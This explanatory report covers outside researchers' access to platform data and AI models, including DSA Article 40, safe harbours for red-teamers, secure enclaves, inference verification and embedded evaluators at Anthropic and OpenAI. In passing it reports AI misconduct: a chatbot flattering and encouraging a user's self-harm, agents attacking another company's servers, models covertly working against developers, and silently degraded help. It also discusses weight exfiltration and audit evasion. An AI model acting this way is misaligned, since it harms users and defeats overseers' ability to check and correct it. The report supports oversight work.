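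The order of publication also affected what the public learned. The first four papers included the experiments that changed people's feeds. Meta's researchers had suggested finishing the experiments first, and had told Wagner they expected these to show the smallest effects. The suggestion had an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse. But Meta's Nick Clegg then cited the four papers as part of a growing body of research that found little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed. The project had planned 17 papers, and Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists six up to December 2024. Even if all the papers are accurate, the public could get a misleading picture from the ones that came out first.

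Researchers also can't repeat the project to check it. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that knowledge from one-off online experiments goes out of date quickly because the platforms change fast.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in seven leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% of the papers made any such tie visible. These ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms' structure affects what spreads.

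That pattern would worry someone investigating whether a platform's design caused harm. If companies support more studies of careless users than of their own algorithms, the published evidence will tend to explain harm by what users did. The pattern doesn't show that any particular finding is wrong, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't claim to have proved that funding caused it. They also define a tie broadly, since one co-author's work with a Google employee three years earlier can be enough.

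### Half the users missing

Social Science One, which two American professors founded in 2018, was an earlier attempt to give academics Facebook data without letting the company choose the studies. Its main dataset showed how many people had viewed, clicked on and shared particular web links. Facebook added random noise to the numbers to prevent anyone from identifying individual users.

In September 2021, Facebook admitted that the US figures left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't infer from their activity. The company called this a mistake and apologised. Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, had noticed that the data didn't match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Detecting a faked company audit would likewise require a second source to compare it with.

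The missing users were a more serious problem than the noise. Noise makes an estimate less precise, and researchers can allow for it if they know how much the company added. Leaving out a particular kind of user biases the estimate, and adding more data with the same gap doesn't fix it. If politically active users got 10% of their news from untrustworthy sites and an equally large group of other users got 4%, the true average would be 7%, but a dataset missing the second group would give 10%. Until Facebook corrected the data, studies using the US figures could support conclusions only about politically active Americans, though some had described American users in general.

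To criticize a study that relied on Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues also had to use data from Meta. Their 24% figure comes from this dataset, which Facebook hasn't updated since 2022.

### Closed accounts at New York University

Researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory collected their own data instead. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. The researchers compared these advertisements with Facebook's public library of political advertisements and found that some were missing from it.

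In August 2021, Facebook shut down the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to the library's data interface and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking popular posts. This made it much harder for them to compare what volunteers saw with Facebook's own records, and so to determine how complete the library was or whom political advertisers were targeting.

Facebook said the extension broke its rules against scraping (the automated copying of data from a website) and collected information about people who hadn't agreed to it. The company had good reason to worry about researchers with data. A few years earlier, an academic had used a personality quiz to collect information on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and had passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook later agreed to tighter privacy rules with the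 US Federal Trade Commission.

These concerns don't justify closing the accounts in this case. The extension's users chose to install it, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the code and found that it didn't collect users' own posts or information about their friends. Facebook also cited its agreement with the Commission, but a Commission official wrote that the agreement didn't prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

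### What Article 40 lets researchers demand

The European Union has tried to take this decision away from companies. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to data from very large platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

| | Article 40(4) | Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers whom a regulator has vetted | Other researchers too, including those at non-profit groups |
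| What data they can get | Internal data that the public can't see | Data that is publicly accessible on the service |
| Whom they ask | A national regulator, which then makes a formal request to the company | The company |

Both routes are for research on "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, children, public health and mental well-being. To pass the vetting, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, show that they need it, and publish their results free of charge.

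The regulator in the country where a company has its EU base decides on researchers' requests for its data. For most of these companies, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which covered 15 of the 25 designated services in 2025, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. A company can suggest how researchers should get the data, but the regulator chooses, under the rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The company can also ask for changes to a request, enter mediation or go to court, according to another law firm, Matheson.

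Article 40(4) would have helped with Wagner's complaint about permission, because the company no longer decides which studies go ahead. It helps less with the users missing from the Social Science One data, because the company still extracts the data and a vetted researcher may not notice if something is missing.

Researchers have been slow to benefit from the system. In an Irish survey before it opened, 103 of 116 respondents planned to apply within a year, and they expected to make 602 requests in total. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's application, one of the first, for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, after finding that the application failed five of seven requirements.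 The team hadn't proved that its members were eligible, because it had sent documents in a language that wasn't official in Ireland.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation. They treated their request like a research grant application, when it was a legal procedure that needed lawyers and security staff. They also accept that access to such sensitive data should require strict safeguards. But a university with few lawyers may struggle to meet them, even if its research question is good.

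In May 2026, the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) still described a meeting with platforms as a way to help launch the first requests. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch, an early applicant, wanted to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many read only the AI-written summary. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reported in September that the group was already using its vetted access to investigate this.

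Enforcement has gone further for public data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules, in part by imposing tight limits on researchers and blocking them from scraping. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision confirms that platforms can't ban such scraping by contract or use high prices to restrict research. If this had applied to the Ad Observatory, Facebook would have had a weaker case for closing the Observatory's accounts.

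In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). But X is fighting the fine in court, and the US government has said it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, updated in October, notes that Amazon and Zalando both lost court challenges to their designation as very large platforms and have appealed. He adds that the courts haven't yet settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the Act. If they can't, a researcher who is refused access has to wait for a regulator to act.

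### Whether ChatGPT's conversations are covered

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The search label is odd for a chatbot. Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German institute GESIS, explains that the Act has no category for very large AI services (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

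The EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine may matter a great deal to anyone studying self-harm. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but people who talk to ChatGPT about their despair are usually not searching the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering information retrieval but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. They also point out that the way OpenAI trains the model affects the search results, so researchers may be able to ask about training even if the chat function is not covered.

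If the broader reading prevails, vetted researchers could request a sample of conversations with users who came to no harm, which the study of donated chat logs lacked. That would be a major advance for studying general causation, but it would help the injured man's family less. Article 40(4) is for research on risks to society, and Goanta and Iamnitchi wonder whether it suits forensic investigations at all. The regulator took nearly four months to refuse their request. At that pace, any log that a developer deletes after 30 days would be gone before the regulator decided.

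Article 40(12) may not help the family either, because it covers only publicly accessible data. Private conversations don't qualify, and a chatbot's answer to a researcher's own test question may not.

### Safe harbours for people who test AI models

Most outsiders who test a chatbot currently do so as ordinary customers, under terms of use that commonly forbid attempts to bypass safeguards or obtain harmful replies. An evaluator who reran the injured man's last conversation 200 times would look much like someone trying to make the chatbot encourage self-harm, and the developer might close the account before the test was finished. Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was documenting that its image generator would reproduce scenes from films.

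In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. To stop wrongdoers from claiming the same protection, a developer could let universities or another independent body decide who qualifies, or review suspensions through a fair appeals process.

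For causal work, an appeals process has an advantage over advance registration because researchers have to explain themselves only after a suspension. Until then, they can test the same system that ordinary users get, whereas registering would reveal to the developer which account to watch and give up the main benefit of covert testing. An abrupt ban may still ruin a study in progress.

Developers have a reasonable case for caution. A criminal looking for instructions on making a weapon can send the same messages as an evaluator and claim to be doing research. Competitors can also collect a model's answers in bulk to train their own models. Longpre and colleagues propose protection that depends on how people conduct the research and what they do with the results. They didn't ask developers to promise never to suspend anyone who claims to be a researcher, which would be reckless.

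*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another group of colleagues, proposes a standard report for faults that researchers find. The report would record details such as the system's version and how to reproduce the fault, and a shared centre would pass it to every affected company. An investigator could start a reconstruction from such a report. The report could also show that a developer knew about a fault before someone came to harm, which outsiders now tend to learn only from whistleblowers or lawsuits.

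Companies have adopted parts of this. Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 offered rewards to invited testers who could get past certain safeguards, mainly those against help with dangerous weapons. Such programmes protect participants, but the company chooses what they test. OpenAI's testers also had to sign confidentiality agreements, so they couldn't freely publish what they found. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that its customers can adopt.

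The broadest commitment is in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing the companies' most capable models and publishing the results. Evaluators must meet conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential user data. However, each company sets the criteria for accepting evaluators into its programme, and someone testing from an ordinary account may not be covered.

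## Whether deep access can be given securely

A safe harbour protects a researcher who sends messages to a chatbot, but it doesn't oblige the developer to show anyone the weights, training data or logs. Developers have serious reasons to refuse that access.

The biggest worry is that someone will copy the weights, because the developer can't get them back or stop the thief from running the model without its safeguards. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Training methods are trade secrets too, and Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Logs contain private conversations. Each outsider with access also gives attackers one more person to deceive and one more computer to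 break into. Government evaluators have the same problem. In October 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described recent changes to the security of its tests and the work that remained.

Even modest access can leak information. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used a model's output probabilities to work out details of its architecture. A malicious evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses could also use it to plan a cyberattack.

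Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use and some newer technical ones. Most of these methods let an evaluator get an answer without leaving with the material behind it.

### Experiments without a copy of the weights

Structured access lets outsiders run approved analyses on a system through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. Charnock and colleagues cite Shevlane (2022) and Bucknall and Trager (2023) for the idea. Bucknall and Trager examined what outside researchers need from such an interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already provided some of this by letting users adjust how a model picks its words. A fuller interface would effectively give an evaluator white-box access.

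Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the injured man's chatbot agreed with him because it had detected his despair. The evaluator sends the developer's server the man's conversation, a neutral conversation, and an instruction to copy certain activations from the neutral run into the man's. The server runs this patching experiment and returns a single number, the probability that the chatbot agrees.

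A dishonest evaluator could try to smuggle out the weights in the results, so the developer limits how much data can leave. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and each result 4 bytes. If the evaluator received a million results a day and could make every byte carry a piece of the weights, copying the model would take about 1,370 years. Anthropic has adopted upload limits for the same reason, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. They estimate that AI services now generate around a terabyte of text a day, so a thief could copy the weights much faster by hiding them in replies to customers.

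These limits don't protect short secrets. A system prompt or a list of data sources would fit into one day's results many times over. So the developer also has to restrict what kind of information the interface returns, and each restriction rules out some experiments.

The evaluator has a different worry because the developer runs the server. The developer can see every experiment, and the evaluator has to trust that the server used the right model and followed the instruction.

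### Reading records on site

Companies considering a merger have a similar problem, because each needs to study the other's secrets before it knows whether they will still be competitors. Brundage and colleagues describe how a small "clean team" reads the confidential records in an isolated room or computer system and stays out of any business decision in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

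An AI developer could similarly bring evaluators to its offices or lend them monitored laptops, show each of them only part of the material, and hold them liable for leaks. Charnock and colleagues also suggest accounts that expire automatically, escorts, and records of every file an evaluator opens.

This arrangement is the best one for open-ended investigation, because evaluators can follow a lead from one document to the next and ask employees what it means. In Rotterdam, the journalists read the code and found the unused script for checking bias. At OpenAI, the investigators discovered that their first transcripts left out most of the attack and asked for more.

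On-site work takes up the developer's staff time, and export controls may prevent foreign evaluators from seeing some material. Evaluators also can't easily tell what they haven't been shown. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to find out, including random samples of the logs, comparisons of public and private documents, and rewards for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do.

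One proposal is to have an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive for evaluators to read. This would help with routine checks, but it would be risky in an investigation of what caused a harm, because the summary may leave out the detail that explains it. The AI agents that read OpenAI's transcripts missed the falsified records in this way.

### Questions that need approval first

Evaluators can also submit code to run on private data without seeing it. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes software called PySyft for this purpose. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined tried the software in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute. Each side published a fake version of its private material in the same format. A researcher used the fakes to write a test and submitted the code. After both sides reviewed and approved it, the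 code ran on the real material, and only the researcher received the results.

The pilot used only public material. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's test. The pilot was meant to show how long the procedure takes. With everyone on one call, it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computation. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind.

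Queries work well when a check of training data produces a total. The journalists in Rotterdam could have used a single query to find out how many of the 52 people under 27 had a fraud label. They only needed to know whether the number was closer to 40 or 10.

Even a total can reveal one person's label. Someone could ask for the number of fraud labels among all 52 people, ask again with one named person left out, and subtract the second answer from the first. The system can prevent this by adding random noise to its answers and limiting repeated questions. An error of up to three would hide any one person's label and still let the journalists tell 40 fraud labels from 10.

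A query could also check Stability AI's statement that it had filtered the LAION images before training. The company could run a program that compares its filtered data with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images and reports the number of matches. Nobody outside the company would need to see the data. The evaluator would still need evidence that the company had trained on this data, such as a fingerprint of the whole dataset recorded at the time of training.

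Checking only a sample takes less work but can miss rare material. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic checked a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training for conflicts with its published principles for Claude. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, and Anthropic stopped running it routinely. An outsider could run the same kind of check through a query system. But if there were 100 harmful examples in a million, a random sample of 10,000 would miss all of them about 37% of the time.

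Approving queries one at a time works poorly for investigations that change direction, because each surprising answer leads to a new question that needs approval. If an investigation took 300 queries and each needed 27 minutes of discussion, the parties would spend 135 hours on approvals. Approving types of query in advance could save time, but only for questions the parties had already thought of.

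### One audit in a secure enclave

The 2024 pilot ran in a secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also makes a signing key from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into it. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each layer of the enclave's software and signs the hashes with this key. The signed statement, called an attestation, lets outsiders check which software is running before they send in anything private.

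In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind on a company's own unreleased weights, those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), either evaluators previously had to hand over their test messages or developers had to hand over their weights. One of the evaluators, the non-profit AI auditor AVERI, used test messages about self-harm and other subjects from a reserve set that no model had ever processed.

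Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

| Stage | Google DeepMind | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Before loading | Checks the attestation | Checks the attestation |
| Loading | Sends in the weights and the code that runs the model | Sends in the test messages, encrypted, and the code for the test |
| Approval | Reviews AVERI's code | Reviews Google's code |
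| Running | Can't see the messages or replies | Can't see the weights |
| Afterwards | Receives no messages or replies | Decrypts the replies and grades them |

Whichever party starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it. When the enclave shuts down, the chip destroys the encryption key for the enclave's memory.

The approval stage is difficult because the code may contain secrets too. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each party hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The other party can then be confident that its material won't leak through the hidden code, even though it can't read that code.

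The pilot did not fully meet this standard. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite using listed functions, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of it. An enclave's protection also assumes that the cloud company and the chipmaker won't conspire against the user. In the pilot, the cloud company was Google, which also owned the model and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. That seems acceptable for a cooperative pilot, but an evaluator investigating a harm that Google had reason to conceal should want another company's cloud and an independent check of the attestation.

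The enclave protected the weights, but AVERI used it only to send messages and read replies, which is black-box access. The main gain was that Google could not see what AVERI asked, whereas Meta could watch Japanese regulators' searches and clean up the results. But Google knew it was loading a model for an audit, so a dishonest company in its position could have loaded a better-behaved one.

The same hardware could run deeper experiments, such as patching, if both parties approved the code. Model size is a bigger obstacle. The pilot used one Nvidia H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, and enclaves on such chips slow the work by less than 5%. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 specialists, describes current enclaves as generally unsuitable for the largest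 models and weak against sophisticated physical attacks. Linking many enclaves also creates new ways for information to leak, because the timing of messages between chips can reveal something about the model.

Enclaves may help sooner with private logs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a prototype in which a language model processes sensitive text inside an H100 enclave while a second model monitors it. A developer could use a similar system to count how often its chatbot claimed to be sentient to users who came to no harm, and release only the count. That would supply the comparison group missing from the study of donated logs. People would still have to check a sample of the model's labels, perhaps using conversations that users had agreed to share.

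### Proving which model replied

An investigator who tests a model after an injury needs to know that it is the same model the user was talking to. That would have been hard to establish in the week of the OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. An attestation made during an audit helps only if something also links the audited model to the reply the user received.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to link an audit to the model that customers later use. An enclave tests a model and publishes a signed record of the result, with hashes of the model and the test. When a customer uses the model, another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the record, then signs each reply together with the customer's message and that hash. The operator of a self-driving car could use these records in court to show that the model driving at the time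 of an accident was the one that had passed the audit.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights, on an ordinary processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 word fragments, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics chip without an enclave. The paper's summary gives a figure of 21.7 times, which matches the cost on an ordinary processor without an enclave. The low overhead on the H100 suggests that most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor.

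Cryptography can provide a proof that doesn't depend on trusting a chipmaker. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its weights. With each reply, it produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a model with this fingerprint computed the reply but reveals nothing else about the weights. Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. For Llama 2 with seven billion weights, Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* reports 388 seconds to produce a proof for one query and 2.36 seconds to check it. The AViD report expects the gap to keep closing and considers real-time proofs for the largest models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

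*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, to reduce this delay. The developer commits to a fingerprint of the values the model computed while producing its reply, and the customer asks to see a small, randomly chosen part of the calculation. A developer that had used a different model would probably fail the first check, because nearly every value would be wrong, but a small, local change to the calculation might pass many checks.

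An investigator with access to the model can also rerun the message with the same random seed and compare the replies, allowing for small numerical differences. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* shows that a model's output probabilities always lie on a particular geometric surface, and that producing probabilities on that surface isn't feasible without the weights. An investigator could use this to identify the model, but only if the developer recorded the probabilities, because a family's transcript contains only words.

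Anthropic set out to build a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing replies so that anyone checking them can attribute them to one set of weights. It did so because sophisticated attackers might one day alter its models after training, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). In October 2026, the company reported that the prototype worked on its live service. It had also begun signing all text passed between its internal systems, which had already exposed one rare and harmless fault. It now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks several methods can give the same assurance.

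Anthropic built this to protect itself, and its announcement doesn't mention checks by outsiders. If only the company can verify the signatures, a family still has to trust its account of which model replied. The family would be much better off if each reply came with a signature that anyone could check against a public list of versions, because the company couldn't change its account later.

The signature would have to cover more than the weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* recounts that when Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026, the documentation warned that the system would silently give worse help if a classifier detected someone using it to develop frontier language models. The weights could be identical whether or not the help was degraded. Grok's behaviour changed overnight because someone edited its system prompt. A useful signature would therefore include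 hashes of the system prompt, the filters and the settings. The developer could keep their contents secret until a court or investigator asked for them, and the hashes would then show whether it had produced the originals. But a hash can't restore anything the developer has deleted.

### Three levels of access and four of assurance

Developers and evaluators also need to agree on how much access a given evaluation requires. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make this more precise. Each includes everything in the level before it:

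| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, chain of thought, earlier training versions, a version that doesn't refuse, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, the filters' decisions | Activations, gradients, custom training methods, the filters themselves |
| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, a description of the safeguards | Deployment settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed breakdown of the training data, scaffolding, full internal test reports |
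| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Practice in January 2026 | Best practice | State of the art | Untried by outsiders on closed models |

Practice was often worse than the table suggests. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Developers had at various times offered most of the model access in Level 2, but Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had told evaluators more about training data than Level 1 requires.

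Level 1 is already quite useful for investigating a harm. If the injured man's family supplied the transcript and the developer had kept the right version of the model, an evaluator could rerun his last conversation with the filters on and off and read the chain of thought. Level 3 would allow patching. But Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for testing dangerous abilities, mostly before release, and no level includes logs of users' conversations.

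Brundage and colleagues' proposal covers more of a company's activities. They want independent auditors to check developers' claims about safety and security, including the risk that a chatbot encourages addiction or self-harm. Their four assurance levels describe how far others can rely on the findings:

| Level | Length | Main access | Rough cost | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
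| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries, output scores, chain of thought, some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company tells them |
| 2 | Months | Grey-box access, interviews, decision records, some training data, information on past incidents | $1 million or more | That the records they sample are typical and the company isn't deceiving them |
| 3 | Years | White-box access, training data, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring equipment works |
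| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections of chips and buildings, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat |

The costs are rough estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered Level 1 the peak of current practice, thought Level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and called Level 4 infeasible for now. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes significantly, which would stop a developer from using an old result to defend a new version.

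A longer table in the proposal lists 37 kinds of access. Ordinary office records, such as approval emails, decision logs, board minutes and users' complaints, may be the most valuable for investigating design causes. They could show who knew about testers' doubts before OpenAI released its flattering update, which no experiment on the model could reveal. The table also includes logs from deployed systems, which Charnock and colleagues' levels leave out.

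Brundage and colleagues group output scores with black-box access in their first level, but Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box access. A contract should therefore list exactly what the evaluator will receive.

Access arrangements at the end of 2026 don't all fit one level. The investigators at OpenAI had transcripts and interviews but no model, while AVERI could query a model in an enclave but had no record of how Google built it. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic goes further than either. Each arrangement took preparation, and Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing costs. Developers and evaluators would do best to agree on terms before harm occurs, so that the logs still exist when an investigation starts.

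## Who sets the scope and edits the findings

An evaluator can see everything a developer has and still be unable to tell the public what caused a harm. For example, an evaluator working at the company behind the injured man's chatbot might find an email in which a manager overruled testers' warnings that the chatbot agreed with people too readily. If her contract covers only the risk that the model will help people make weapons, she may have no right to ask the manager about the email. If the contract lets the company remove confidential material from her report, the public may learn only that the release process had weaknesses.

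Terms like these became a public issue in late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI took in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its staff and internal systems. The company usually keeps a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. Some contracts also let it veto the whole report.

### Five agreements at two companies

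In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made a similar promise.

Six METR employees had started work at Anthropic by mid-October, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings. Apollo Research published its own account of the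 terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the others.

| Evaluator | What it can reach | What it is there to examine | Money, publication and disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people, ongoing) | Internal tools and systems, on employee-like terms | Whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, any incidents, and the alignment of its models and training | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
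| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected released and unreleased models, earlier training versions, training data, monitoring records | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI (first phase, one training run) | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the run | OpenAI can redact confidential material and request delays |
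| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | A few models, including at least one internal-only model, with raw reasoning text, test transcripts and safety documents | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing. Disputes can go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals | How to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire will publish findings as the work goes on |

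Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract job for OpenAI, and that the four agreements together fall short of Altman's promise. He still welcomes them, because nobody forced OpenAI to make them. Anthropic also varies its terms, giving METR's team more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators.

OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, so an injury to someone using a released chatbot would mostly fall outside them. They are more relevant to the Hugging Face attack, whose investigators could not ask how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. Apollo Research will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing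 only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

Scope can limit a causal conclusion even when the evaluator directs the work, as in METR's agreement with OpenAI. METR can compare versions of the model from different points in one large training run and see when an unwanted behavior appeared. Another run without a particular reward would help METR find out whether that reward caused the behavior, but the first phase covers only one run.

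Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Such a record would have helped in the Meta election project, where the official observer couldn't tell whether Meta had refused a request for network data or misunderstood it.

### Clauses that can hide a cause

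Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI had never released the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Under this restriction, an evaluator who worked out why such a model had attacked another company could not publish the explanation, though the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the unredacted findings. The committee could press for changes, but the company whose servers the agents broke into might never learn why it was attacked.

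Apollo Research also cannot publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Under these terms, the Hugging Face investigators would have needed confirmation before publishing an OpenAI researcher's remark that the company had trained agents to collaborate.

The rule is reasonable because an employee may misremember, or describe a plan that the company later dropped. Apollo can also say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But a remark like this is often the first clue to a cause in the system's design, and an evaluator can confirm it independently only if the agreed scope includes the relevant training records.

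The redaction clause protects unfavourable findings, but it still lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion if that evidence is confidential. When a system's design caused the harm, that evidence usually consists of trade secrets such as training methods, data and rewards. A company acting in good faith could therefore leave the conclusion in place and have most of the evidence for it removed.

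### Two METR reviews of Anthropic

METR published two pieces of work in the autumn of 2026 that show the difference between access and terms. Neither investigated a harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report on the risks from its models. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none altered a conclusion. METR had agreed to these terms before the embedding arrangement. Readers therefore got everything METR wanted to say. Because METR had only the report, it could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning was coherent, but not whether the report left out inconvenient facts.

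METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

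METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

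Through deep access, the public still learned something that the October terms would probably have kept hidden. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this was more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

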